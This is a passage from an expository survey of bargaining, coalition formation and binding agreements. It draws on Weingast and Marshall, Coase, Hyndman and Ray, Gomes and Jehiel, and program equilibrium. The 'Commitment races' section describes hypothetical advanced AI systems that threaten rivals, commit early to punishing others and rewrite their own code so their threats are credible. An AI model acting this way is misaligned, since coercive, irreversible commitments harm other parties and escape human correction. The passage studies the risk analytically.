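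In their model, only the committee responsible for a subject can bring bills on it to a vote. Members keep their seats as long as they are reelected and want to stay, and they bid for vacant seats on the committees that matter most to their voters. The agency's supporters can therefore sit on the committee that oversees it. If the dam builders later propose a bill to abolish the agency, the committee can refuse to bring it to a vote, even if a majority would support it. Members give up influence over other subjects in return for greater control over their own. Weingast and Marshall compare this with a firm that buys its supplier because a contract would be too hard to enforce.

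Such rights could preserve the trade between P and R on the council. Suppose the council reached (2, 2.5) by passing both changes in one bill. P and Q would later want to cut schools back to 2, while Q and R would want to raise roads back to 3. If R controlled the schools committee and P controlled the roads committee, each could block the change that hurt them. The trade would last even if P and R didn't trust each other. But committee control would not be enough for them to make the trade through separate votes, because whoever voted second would still have a reason to refuse.

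Weingast and Marshall state that this protection works "as long as the property rights system is maintained". In their argument, one general promise to respect committees' rights replaces many separate promises. Members may find the general promise easier to keep, since an attack on one committee could put every other member's committee seat at risk. But a majority can still break it, and Weingast and Marshall do not derive its stability from members' incentives.

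### Party membership as a bond

Cox and McCubbins look for that incentive in political parties, which Weingast and Marshall assumed had no control over individual members. They studied House Democrats when the party held a majority. A long-standing rule required members of the party caucus to support its choices for Speaker, committee chairs and committee seats. Cox and McCubbins interpret membership as also requiring support for the main House rules, although they acknowledge that the caucus rules did not say so explicitly.

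A legislator expelled from the caucus for breaking ranks would lose their committee seats, their seniority, and the favors colleagues owed them. They might also lose the party's nomination at the next election. To attract defectors, a new majority would therefore have to offer them more than they stood to lose.

Riker's question also applies to the caucus, since its members can change its rules. But part of the deposit is outside their control, because many voters are attached to a party label and a rival coalition of legislators cannot promise that these voters will follow a defector. If losing these voters would outweigh what a member could gain by overturning the rules, the member has a reason to obey them, and no vote in the House can remove that reason.

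Riker's objection means that a rule alone cannot explain a stable policy, though it does not prove that institutions must keep changing. For the policy to last, either someone outside the group must enforce the rule, or enough members must have their own reasons to obey it even when a majority could gain today by breaking it.

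## Binding agreements and renegotiation by consent

Firms, unlike legislators, can usually go to court when someone breaks an agreement. Coase thought Aivazian and Callen had left this out. In their example, once the laundry has paid the factories to close, nothing stops the factories from reopening the next day, or the laundry from making a separate deal with one of them. Coase found such contracts peculiar because the parties could break them at will.

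### Penalty clauses

Most contracts of this kind run for a set time and make it expensive to leave early. Coase imagined one in which C, a laundry, pays factories A and B to stay closed for some years. A factory that reopened would owe C $10,000 per period. If C made a separate deal with one factory, C would owe the other $20,000 per period. Coase concluded that no firm would then gain by breaking the contract, and that all three would accept these clauses if the alternative was endless recontracting.

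The payment has to go to the firm outside the new pair. Two firms that leave together can settle up privately, so a payment from one to the other doesn't deter them. If A and B both reopen, they owe C a total of 20,000 dollars. If C deserts B for A, C owes B the same amount.

Coase's penalties are much larger than they need to be. Under Aivazian and Callen's three-way division, no pair could gain more than 750 dollars by leaving, so a penalty of 375 dollars per firm would be enough. In general, the two firms with the smallest gains have the most reason to leave. If the largest gain is *m*, in thousands of dollars, the other two firms together hold 5 − *m* and could earn 4 by leaving, so each must face a penalty of at least (*m* − 1)/2. In divide-the-dollar, the two players with the smallest shares together hold 1 − *m* and could take the whole dollar, so each must face a penalty of at least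 *m*/2.

For equal splits, these penalties match the switching costs calculated earlier. The table also includes the case of two firms, where an outsider that joins a departing firm pays no penalty because it has broken no contract. The firms' gains are in thousands of dollars.

| Agreement | Gain from leaving | Parties in breach | Penalty needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms, 1.67 each | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
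| Two firms, 2 each | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Three players, 1/3 of the dollar each | 1/3 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Two players, 1/2 of the dollar each | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

An equal split among all three players needs the smallest penalty to protect it. If the law fixed the penalty for any breach at 1/4 of the dollar, an equal three-way split would last, while player 3 could still break up a pair by offering one of its members a better share. But parties normally write their own penalty clauses, and two players who have taken half each would choose a penalty of at least 1/2.

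These amounts are per period, because the gain from leaving recurs every period. With ten periods left, a single payment would have to be about ten times as large, or somewhat less if the parties discount the future.

Ordinary damages could often replace a penalty clause. If B and C abandon an equal three-way deal, they gain 667 dollars between them, while A loses 1,667. If a court made them compensate A in full, they would be worse off than if they had stayed. More generally, abandoning an efficient deal cannot raise the total, so the firms that leave cannot gain more than the others lose. In divide-the-dollar the two amounts are equal, so full compensation removes the gain exactly. Damages are a useful alternative because American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties far above the harm a breach causes, and Coase's 20,000-dollar penalty might fail that test.

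### How binding contracts break the cycle

A large enough penalty for leaving a contract works like a rule that nobody can leave without the consent of everyone who signed it. The signatories can still agree to waive the penalty and change the contract. In 1997, the economist Peter Bernholz argued that binding contracts would break the cycles that make bargaining unstable.

Every step in the three firms' cycle breaks an earlier deal. Suppose B and C have a binding contract that gains them 2 each, and A wants to work with B instead. A and B now need C's consent. C would lose 2, and A and B together would gain only 2, so compensating C would take their entire gain. The same is true whenever one pair replaces another, because every pair gains 4. Only a three-way deal raises the total, and once all three firms have signed it, no two of them can leave without the third's consent.

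In divide-the-dollar, two players can sign a binding contract to split the dollar without the third player's consent, and changing it requires the consent of both signers. No new deal can raise the total, so any share for the third player would have to come from a signer, who would refuse. The first two players to sign therefore keep the dollar.

This reasoning rules out a cycle, but it does not show that the firms will reach the three-way deal. They might sign nothing while each holds out for better terms, or two of them might sign a contract and then fail to agree with the third on how to share the remaining 1,000 dollars.

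### Bargaining that never closes

Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, studied what happens when players can always propose a new agreement but can change an existing one only by consent. In each period, the players receive their payoffs from the current agreement, and one of them may propose a change. If everyone whose approval is required accepts, the new agreement takes effect. Otherwise, the old one continues.

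In Ray's book, a proposer needs the approval of anyone who would join or leave a coalition, and of anyone whose coalition would keep the same members but whose share of its earnings would change. Someone who never signed an agreement has no right to veto changes to it.

Hyndman and Ray proved that if there are no externalities, meaning that a group's agreement doesn't affect the payoffs of outsiders, every equilibrium ends in an efficient absorbing state, which is an efficient agreement that the players never leave. This is true even if players reward and punish one another for past behavior. The three-firm example meets the condition because a deal between two firms leaves the third firm's profit unchanged. With externalities, the result still holds for three players but can fail for four.

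The proof first shows that payoffs must settle down. Let *u* be what a player receives in the current period, and let *V* be the average value per period of everything the player expects from now on, with later periods discounted. A player who refuses every change can keep *u* forever, so *V* is at least *u*. If *V*′ is the value the player expects to have in the next period, then

*V* = (1 − *δ*)*u* + *δV*′.

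*V* is a weighted average of *u* and *V*′, and *u* is no larger than *V*, so *V*′ cannot be smaller than *V*. A player's prospects therefore never worsen on average. They also cannot improve without limit, so they eventually level off, and so do the payments. Coase's cycle violates the first step of this argument, because a firm that gains 2.67 in one deal drops to 0 in the next without agreeing to the change.

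The second part of the proof shows that players will not settle on an inefficient agreement. If another agreement would make everyone better off, any player can propose it without risk, because the existing contract continues if somebody refuses.

### Two firms first, then three

Suppose firms A and B sign a contract that earns them 2 each, while firm C earns nothing. The three firms could earn another 1 in total, but only if they all work together. If each firm is equally likely to make the next proposal, each can expect a third of this extra 1, which brings their average gains to 2.33 each for A and B and 0.33 for C.

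A and B leave C out at first because the first proposer does better by signing with one partner and admitting the third firm later. Before anyone has signed, all three firms are in the same position, and a patient C would refuse any offer below about 1.67, a third of the full 5. Once A and B are bound to each other, C can no longer tempt either of them away, so it will settle for about 0.33.

If the firms are patient and the proposer is chosen at random, the proposer initially gains 2.67 and its partner 1.33, the same as when the first deal is final. But when the deal can be renegotiated, they admit the third firm one period later, and the gains become 3 for the proposer, 1.67 for its partner and 0.33 for the third firm. The delay costs the firms 1,000 dollars once, instead of in every period.

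Ray gives a similar example with an employer and two identical workers. The employer and one worker can produce 1, and all three can produce more than 1 but less than 1.5. If contracts are final and the players are patient, the employer hires only one worker. If they can renegotiate, the employer hires the second worker later. The first worker ends up with about as much as the employer, and the second gets less. The second worker cannot undercut the first because nobody can change the first worker's contract without that worker's consent.

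Seidmann and Winter (1998), in *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation*, had already found that players in their model always end up in the grand coalition if they can go on negotiating after they carry out an agreement. If they must leave the game once they carry out an agreement, they may never form it. As Ray explains, this result assumed that coalitions could only expand and that the players' behavior didn't depend on the past. Hyndman and Ray dropped both assumptions.

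Even when everyone consents, physical investments can make an agreement hard to change. In Ray's example, a factory that has stayed out of a pollution agreement can join cheaply if it only has to attach a filter. If the owners would have to rebuild the factory, they may never join.

### Conditions of the theorem

When players' choices depend on past play, they can get stuck at an inefficient outcome, which the proof has to rule out. Ray describes four people who can earn 3 if they all cooperate. Players 1 and 2 can earn 1 as a pair, as can players 3 and 4. Suppose both pairs have formed, so cooperation among all four would add 1. If everyone expects a person who rejects a four-way proposal to then demand this whole gain, each person has a reason to reject any proposal that shares it. If nobody expects a proposal to succeed, nobody has a positive reason to make one, and the gain goes unclaimed.

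Ray excludes this outcome by assuming that people are "benign". They put their own payoff first, but if a change would not affect it, they prefer others to be better off. In the example, making a proposal does not reduce the proposer's payoff, because their existing contract stays in force. Others will reject the proposal only if they expect to do better by rejecting it. A benign player will therefore make the proposal whether or not they expect the others to accept it.

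This assumption is mild compared with much of what experiments have found. Ray cites several experiments in which people gave up some of their own money to reach a more efficient result. But the assumption excludes a rival who would rather see a competitor do badly, and firms that might want to bargain this way are often competitors. Ray's proof also assumes that the number of possible agreements is finite and that players don't randomize.

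The theorem compares each agreement only with other fixed agreements. In another of Ray's examples, two players can choose among contracts that pay them 5 and 1, 2 and 2, or 1 and 5. If they have settled on 2 and 2, neither of the other contracts is better for both. Alternating between the two unequal contracts would give each player an average of 3. But if a contract can specify only the current arrangement, the player who receives 5 first can refuse to switch. To alternate, the players would need a contract that also committed them to the later changes.

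### When agreements cannot bind the future

Many groups cannot make even simple lasting contracts. For example, a majority in today's legislature can rarely stop the next legislature from changing its policy. In *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, Gomes and Jehiel (2004) examined how much patient, farsighted players lose when they can make only spot contracts, which commit them to an immediate action but to nothing later. In their model, players can pay one another to agree to a change.

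With long-term contracts, the players reach the efficient outcome at once. If they were heading for anything worse, one of them could propose a contract to stay at the efficient outcome forever, with payments that made everyone better off. The proposer could withdraw the contract if anyone refused.

In their voting example of spot contracts, three players choose among four policies, and any two can change the policy. In each period, all three are equally likely to make a proposal. The table shows what each player receives per period, before any payments between them.

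| Policy | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| *c* | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| *d* | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

All three players prefer *d* to every other policy. Impatient players, with *δ* below 0.46, move to *d* and stay there. But when *δ* is 0.9, the players leave *d* even if they start there, and they never return. They cycle through *a*, *b* and *c*, spending a third of their time at each. On average, each player receives about 0.83 per period, roughly half of what they would get at *d*.

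To see why *d* does not last, suppose everyone expected the players to return to it from any other policy and then stay. Players 1 and 2 could move to *a*, which would reduce their combined income from 3.2 to 2.5 for one period. Player 3 would receive nothing at *a* and would pay a lot to go back. Returning to *d* raises the total by 2.3 per period, and whoever proposes the return can claim all of that gain. The proposer will be player 1 or 2 with probability two-thirds. The pair can therefore expect 2.5 + (2/3) × 2.3, or about 4.0 per period, more than the 3.2 they get by staying at *d*.

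The players don't carry out this plan in equilibrium, because once they are at *a*, returning to *d* is no longer the most profitable move. Players 2 and 3 prefer to move to *c*, which leaves player 1 with nothing and strengthens their position against player 1. Player 1 prefers to move to *b*, which does the same to player 2. Patience makes the problem worse here, because patient players will improve their bargaining position even at a short-term loss that would deter impatient ones.

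### Threats and coordinated refusals

Spot contracts can produce an efficient outcome if they include threats. Gomes and Jehiel consider a contract that specifies what happens if a player refuses to sign. The proposer asks the other two players to pay for staying at *d*. If player 1 refuses, players 2 and 3 will move to *c*, the worst policy for player 1. The contract contains similar threats against players 2 and 3.

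In equilibrium, the other players pay the proposer, and the policy stays at *d*. This is a form of blackmail, but it wastes nothing. The proposer collects all 4.8 for that period and the others receive nothing. Since all three are equally likely to propose, each averages 1.6 per period.

The threats stop working if the players who receive the offer can coordinate their replies. Gomes and Jehiel model this by letting them hire someone to answer for them and maximize their joint payoff. If both refuse, the proposer is left alone and cannot change the policy. The proposer can then make only simple offers, which change nothing unless everyone approached accepts, and these lead to the cycle. Players who can resist threats together are therefore worse off on average, getting about 0.83 per period when they could have had 1.6.

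### When spot contracts are enough

Gomes and Jehiel identify a condition under which patient players will settle on an efficient outcome even with simple offers. Some efficient outcome must exist from which no group can move, in one or more steps, to an outcome that is worse for someone whose consent the group did not need. Players then cannot improve their bargaining position by leaving the efficient outcome, because they cannot hurt anyone who might pay them to come back.

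In the voting example, *d* fails this test because players 1 and 2 can move to *a* without player 3's consent. If leaving *d* required all three votes, *d* would pass the test, and the players would reach it after a finite number of moves. A majority could still make every other change. Gomes and Jehiel don't recommend unanimity in general, since it can be very inefficient in other settings.

The condition is sufficient however likely each player is to make proposals. If no outcome meets it, patient players will lose value in the long run under some proposal probabilities but may still do well under others. In the voting example, *d* is harder to sustain when the player whom the others could hurt seldom gets to propose.

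Gomes and Jehiel prove that, except in unusual cases, sufficiently patient players end up in the same long-run pattern whichever outcome they start from. Placing the three voters at *d* would therefore have no lasting effect unless someone also changed the rule for leaving it.

The same test gives different results for the two versions of the three-firm example. When any pair can leave a three-way deal at will, B and C can reduce A's gain from 1.67 to 0 without A's consent, so the deal fails the test. When leaving requires every signatory's consent, the deal passes. Gomes and Jehiel add that, under this rule, the core is no longer empty in games like this one. The usual definition of the core assumes that a group can leave a larger coalition without the consent of the members it leaves behind.

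### Property rights and cycling in the laboratory

Aivazian and colleagues found that ill-defined property rights made cycling and waste worse in their experiments. They therefore suggest that particular assignments of rights could solve the empty-core problem, as making the factories liable does in the laundry example.

Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, tested whether people need secure property rights to bargain efficiently and found, by contrast, that such rights had only a limited effect. Their result may differ largely because they studied bargaining between two parties, where neither can leave for a third. Secure rights may matter more when a partner can take a better offer from somebody else.

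Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, observed bargaining in which no agreement was binding. Their 72 participants in Vienna played a version of divide-the-dollar in groups of three, with new groups in each of 20 rounds. Their screens showed a triangle of circles, each representing a way to divide 12 points. At the end of each second, if at least two players had selected the same circle, the group received 12 points, divided as that circle specified. Players could switch circles at any time but could not send messages. A round ended after a total of 30 seconds of agreement, when the group had shared 360 points. Only one round counted for payment, and its 360 points were worth 36 euros.

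The table shows the results for the last ten rounds.

| Points per second | Share of agreement time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| 6, 6, 0 | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Other splits between two players | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Other splits among three players | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

These durations imply about 15 separate agreements in each 30-second round. Players mostly switched to whichever agreement immediately paid them more, much as the firms do in Aivazian and Callen's story. For two-thirds of the time, one player received nothing. The equal three-way split lasted much longer than any other agreement, and its average duration rose from 3.7 seconds in the first ten rounds to 6.3 in the last ten. Tremewan and Vanberg found evidence that both fairness and risk aversion could explain its appeal, and they found that loyalty could hold some coalitions together.

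The groups lost nothing from all this movement because the clock stopped whenever they had no agreement, so the experiment measures instability but not waste. It also had no treatment with binding agreements, so it cannot show directly what contracts would have changed.

The payments suggest that binding contracts might have spread the money less evenly than constant recontracting did. Participants earned an average of 12 euros from the bargaining, with a standard deviation of 4 euros. If the first pair in every group had signed a binding contract to split the points equally, two players would have received 18 euros each and the third nothing, for a standard deviation of about 8.5 euros.

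## What binding agreements leave unsolved

A binding contract protects only the people who sign it, so everyone has a reason to sign early. When an agreement also affects outsiders, even permanent contracts may fail to produce an efficient outcome.

### The player left out

A binding contract that gives players 1 and 2 half the dollar each is stable and wastes nothing. But player 3 has nothing to offer in return for a share, and so cannot get one.

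An outsider's share depends on how much the outsider can add to the total gain. In the three-firm example, the firm that joins last raises the total from 4 to 5 and can expect about a third of the increase. In divide-the-dollar, the third player gets nothing because they add nothing to the total.

If each player is equally likely to be the one left out, each expects 1/3 of the dollar before anyone signs. Players who dislike risk would prefer a guaranteed equal share. For someone who values money by its square root, a two-thirds chance of getting half the dollar is worth only as much as getting 22 cents for certain. All three would therefore gain by agreeing in advance to an equal division. But if two of them meet first, each can get 1/2 for certain, and neither needs the equal division to protect them from being left out.

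A law could protect player 3 by requiring all three signatures. Every division of the dollar would then be in the core, including very unequal ones, and any player could refuse to sign until offered more. A cooling-off period would be less effective. If signatories could withdraw within a week, player 3 could offer player 2 a better share, and recontracting would resume until the week ran out, when whichever pair had an agreement would keep the dollar.

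### Spending to be first

Suppose the three players can spend money to sign an agreement sooner. The two who spend the most split the dollar equally, and nobody gets their spending back. If all three spent the same amount below 50 cents, any of them could guarantee a share by spending slightly more. If all three spent 50 cents, each would lose money on average. No fixed amount is stable, so in equilibrium the players choose their spending at random.

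These random amounts range from 0 to 1/2. A player who spends nothing comes last and gains nothing. Players randomize only among amounts that are equally profitable on average, so every other amount in the range must also yield an average profit of zero. On average, each player spends 1/3 and the race uses up the whole dollar.

The waste is smaller when luck helps decide who comes first. Suppose each player's chance of coming first equals their share of the total spending. The winner takes 2/3 and gives 1/3 to a randomly chosen partner, as patient players do under the closed rule. Coming first is then worth 2/3, and not coming first is worth 1/6 on average. In equilibrium each player spends 1/9, so the race uses up a third of the dollar.

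The same kind of race could cost the three firms more than they gain by cooperating fully. When patient firms can renegotiate, the first proposer ends up with $3,000 per period and the other two average $1,000. If luck matters in the same way, the firms together spend the equivalent of about $1,330 per period on the race, but moving from a two-firm deal to a three-way deal gains them only $1,000.

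Players may also sign before they know enough to choose well. A firm that spends a month studying which partner would suit it best may find that the other two have already signed with each other. If a deal doesn't affect outsiders, players can eventually correct a poor choice of partner by agreeing to renegotiate, although the early signatories keep their bargaining advantage. A party that has made a binding commitment on its own, with no way to be released, may be unable to correct a mistake.

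### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems may have reason to bind themselves as early as possible. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and disregard how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will usually give in to a credible threat itself. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw away their steering wheel wins because the other must swerve.

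An agent is second in this sense if it learns of a rival's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing sooner.

The worst outcomes occur when two agents each commit without knowing that the other has done so. Suppose two players have to divide a dollar, and each can either commit to demanding 2/3 or wait. If only one commits, the other accepts 1/3. If both wait, they split the dollar equally, and if both commit, they get nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits a third of the time, so they lose the dollar one time in nine. If the commitment were instead to demand 9/10, each would commit 80 per cent of the time, and they would lose the dollar 64 per cent of the time.

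Even agents that mean to be fair can clash. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could hope to get. Suppose two players are splitting a dollar and player 2 has no use for more than half of it. The Nash solution gives each player 1/2, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 2/3 and player 2 1/3. If each player insists on the standard that favors them, their claims add up to 7/6 of the dollar, and they could end up in a ruinous conflict over the extra sixth.

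One objection is that a highly intelligent system would foresee a commitment race and avoid it. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit is strongest early, before the system has had time to think the problem through. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that software could make lasting and credible commitments by changing its own code, and that concern for reputation might restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. These replies show how a commitment race could happen, but not how likely one is. Kokotajlo wrote that he was not certain the problem was big.

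The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligent system could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster. Ignoring a rival cannot prevent the overlap itself, because two agents that ignore each other are in the same position as players who commit without knowing about each other.

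Less rigid commitments could reduce the damage. If player 2 thinks 1/2 is fair and player 1 demands 2/3, player 2 could commit to accepting that demand with a probability slightly below 3/4. Player 1 would then average slightly less than 1/2 and would gain nothing by making the higher demand. If player 1 still demanded 2/3 on principle, the players would lose the dollar about a quarter of the time instead of every time.

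An agent could also make its terms depend on how the other agent makes decisions. It would offer a fair division to any agent whose decision procedure reliably accepts one, and worse terms to an agent that had committed to taking more. Its rivals would then gain by showing they were fair instead of by committing first. But this would work only if the agents could inspect each other's procedures and had similar ideas of fairness.

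A commitment could instead allow revision if the agent later learned of something it had never considered, such as another reasonable standard of fairness. The two systems in Kokotajlo's example might then avoid their conflict. The difficulty is limiting what counts as a reason to revise. If an agent gives way whenever it learns that a rival has made a firmer commitment, it is in the same position as the driver who has to swerve.

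### Four players who cannot stay at the best outcome

Contracts that signatories can change only by consent lead to efficiency if they don't affect outsiders. But Hyndman and Ray found that when contracts do affect outsiders, some four-player games remain inefficient from every starting point. Ray gives an example in which players 1 and 2 can form a partnership, and so can players 3 and 4. Each pair can form or dissolve its partnership without the other pair's consent. In each period, every player is equally likely to make the next proposal.

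| Partnerships in force | Players 1 and 2 receive | Players 3 and 4 receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 only | 4 each | 4 each |
| None | 5 each | 5 each |
| 3 and 4 only | 0 each | 10 each |
| Both | 2 each | 2 each |

Suppose only players 1 and 2 have a partnership. If they dissolve it, everyone's payoff rises from 4 to 5. But players 3 and 4 can then form a partnership and take 10 each, leaving players 1 and 2 with nothing. Players 1 and 2 will respond by forming theirs again, which raises their payoffs from 0 to 2 each but cuts those of players 3 and 4 from 10 to 2. Players 3 and 4 then do better by dissolving their partnership, which returns the players to where they started.

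If players 1 and 2 are patient, they will foresee this and stay together. Each would gain 1 for one period by dissolving their partnership, but there is then an even chance that player 3 or 4 makes the next proposal. If that happens, players 1 and 2 each spend an average of two periods at 0 and then one at 2, losing 10 compared with staying at 4. The expected loss is therefore 5, which outweighs the gain of 1.

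Starting with no partnerships doesn't help, because players 3 and 4 will form one as soon as they can. But they can't keep their 10 each, because players 1 and 2 will form a partnership in response. Ray also describes an equilibrium in which the players never settle, and it too is inefficient.

Players 1 and 2 would need players 3 and 4 to promise never to form a partnership. Ray discusses a similar three-player game and doubts that such a promise would be legally credible. Firms do restrict their executives' future deals through no-compete clauses, but these usually expire. The four players could solve the problem with one contract that gave each of them 5 and required everyone's consent for any change. Ray shows that if the whole group can always match what smaller groups achieve, any payoffs the players settle on must be efficient.

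The result also assumes that behavior depends only on which partnerships are in force. Patient players could stay at 5 if everyone expected a partnership between players 3 and 4 to be punished by a permanent return to 4 each.

### Contracts signed for ransom

Cash payments, which might be expected to solve such problems, can create new ones. In another of Ray's examples, with illustrative numbers, three players receive 4 each per period when no agreement is in force. Any two can sign a contract that makes all three worse off while it lasts, giving the two signatories 3 each and the third player nothing.

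Suppose everyone expected the players to cancel any such contract and then never sign another. Cancelling raises the total from 6 to 12 per period, and the outsider will pay for it. By Ray's equations, being a partner is then worth 5 per period and being the outsider is worth 2, including the payments. If *δ* is above 1/2, two players will therefore sign the harmful contract so that the outsider will pay them to cancel it.

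This resembles the voting game with spot contracts, in which players left the best policy to gain a bargaining advantage. Ray's contracts are permanently binding, but the best outcome is the one in which nobody has signed anything, so no contract protects it.

### Profiting from other people's cooperation

The player outside the agreement does worst in divide-the-dollar, but an outsider can do best when others' cooperation produces benefits that everyone shares. *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) gives a three-player example in which each player gets 2.6 if all act separately. If two cooperate, they get 2.7 each and the third gets 3.7. If all three cooperate, they can get 3.3 each.

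A player who leaves gets 3.7 as long as the other two stay together, which they do because each then gets 2.7 instead of 2.6. If they separated, the player who left would get only 2.6. No arrangement gives all three players at least 3.7, so somebody always has a reason to leave.

Ray and Vohra assume that players who leave cannot return. Without that assumption, the three players could move to an arrangement that gives the outsider 3.9 and the others 2.9 each, which all three prefer to the two-player agreement. But then one of the players getting 2.9 could leave, hoping to get 3.7. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that their model doesn't cover this further bargaining.

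*Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) models pollution control with a similar structure. Each unit of control benefits every region by 1, and a region that produces *z* units pays *z*²/2. A region acting alone produces 1 unit, while each member of a group of *s* regions produces *s* units. With four regions, full cooperation produces 16 units and leaves each region with 16 − 8 = 8. If one region stays out, it produces 1 unit and the other three produce 9 in total. The outsider then gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, and the others get 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 each.

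The regions therefore race to be the first to commit to staying out of the agreement, and the total falls from 32 to 26 when one does.

Adding a fifth region restores full cooperation. If one region stayed out, the other four would not all cooperate, because one of them would stay out too. The first region to stay out would then get only 10.5, while full cooperation gives each region 12.5. Full cooperation fails again with six or seven regions and returns with eight. The threat from a region staying out therefore depends on whether the others would all cooperate without it.

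This also explains how transaction costs can help, as *Costly binding agreements* argues. If one of four regions leaves, the other three are only just willing to cooperate, since any one of them would get the same 5.5 by staying out too. Suppose every agreement costs its members a small fixed amount, which they share equally. One of the three would then stay out, leaving the original outsider with only 5.5. Full cooperation would give each region nearly 8, so all four would sign. This result depends on the tie between cooperating and staying out, and the same small cost would not help in every case.

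A group and an outsider could also make a further agreement. In the four-region case, the outsider's cooperation would add 6 to the total, enough to make every region better off than under the partial agreement. *Efficiency in face of externalities when binding hierarchical agreements are possible* shows that agreements between groups can lead to efficient outcomes in a public-good example and in a standard model of competing firms. But if the regions expected such an agreement, staying out at first would still be an attractive way to get a larger share.

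*Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* (2004) finds that an efficient equilibrium exists for perfectly patient players when what they can get outside an agreement doesn't depend on others' actions. When it does, every equilibrium in which behavior depends only on the current situation may be inefficient.

### When promised payments conflict

Two parties can also fail to cooperate when each can make binding promises to pay the other. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study players who announce such payments before choosing what to do. In one example, two people can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gains 2. If only one does, the contributor loses 1 and the other gains 4, so without payments neither contributes.

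One apparently simple solution is for each person to promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. Neither can then gain by holding back, so both contributing is an equilibrium, with a total gain of 4.

But each person can gain by changing their promise. Suppose the first person offers slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including their own, while the second person's offer stays the same. The second person then contributes, but the first does not. The first person gains nearly 3 and the second almost nothing, so the total falls to 3.

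Jackson and Wilkie show that an outcome of a two-player game can last only if each player gets at least as much as they could if they alone could make offers. In this example, that amount is 3 each, or 6 in total, but the players can gain at most 4 between them. Promised payments can also undermine an efficient equilibrium that existed without them. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's games, each player gets 2 in such an equilibrium but could get 3 if they alone could make offers.

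Their result depends on promises that each person makes alone. If the two people could instead sign one contract that required both to contribute and ruled out other payments, neither could change the terms without the other's consent. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that making offers in turn supports efficient outcomes in more cases than making them simultaneously.

### Insiders who renegotiate

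Outsiders may also have reason to distrust promises made to them. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, a preliminary paper by Miller and Watson (2025), studies a group of insiders who negotiate an agreement and can later renegotiate it. Outsiders take no part in these talks. No court enforces the agreement, so it lasts only if everyone has a reason to follow it.

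If a group of countries promises to reward an outsider for ten years for cutting its emissions now, the insiders can agree at their next meeting to keep the money, and the outsider isn't there to bargain for a share. They can also drop a threat to punish the outsider for ten years if carrying it out would hurt them. Promises to outsiders are therefore credible only until the next renegotiation. If the insiders meet every period, they have to reward cooperation in the period when it happens. If they meet less often, they can credibly promise longer rewards and threaten longer punishments.

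In Miller and Watson's model of climate negotiations, outsiders cut emissions more than otherwise identical insiders but end up with lower payoffs. The insiders pay the outsiders directly for the extra cuts and keep the gains from the agreement. In Ray and Vohra's four-region example, by contrast, the outsider does best. The insiders in that example cannot influence what the outsider does, whereas Miller and Watson assume that the insiders' agreement coordinates everyone's behavior.

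## Verifiable commitments between AI systems

An outsider has reason to doubt a promise that its makers can cancel at their next meeting. Software might remove some of that doubt, because a promise can be written as a program that carries it out. A party that can read the program and be sure it will run knows what the other side will do before relying on it. Game theorists have studied several ways to use such programs. Most of these stop a player from breaking an agreement alone, whereas in endless recontracting, pairs of players break agreements together.

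### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. Both players can submit this one:

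*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The computer compares the two texts and finds that they match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 4. If player 2 submits a program that always defects, the texts differ, player 1's program also defects, and player 2 gets 1. A program that always cooperates would leave player 2 with nothing. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the two programs form an equilibrium. People who want to cooperate only with cooperators have to guess what the other side will do, but the program avoids this guess by checking only the text.

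A longer program does the same for any number of players. It lists what each player should do in normal play and how the others should punish any player who submits a different program. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least their threat point, which is the highest payoff a player can get when all the others try to minimize it.

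The test for identical text is fragile, because two programs that always behave alike will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore study programs that simulate each other in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). One such program cooperates without simulating the other with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates without simulating, and the programs above it in the chain copy that choice. If *ε* is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average. A player who always defects against this program averages 1.25 in the game above, compared with 4 from cooperating.

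If each of three players' programs simulated the other two, each simulation would start 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average. At *ε* = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the number of simulations would tend to grow without end. Programs for three or more players therefore need a more careful design.

### Devices that commit on conditions

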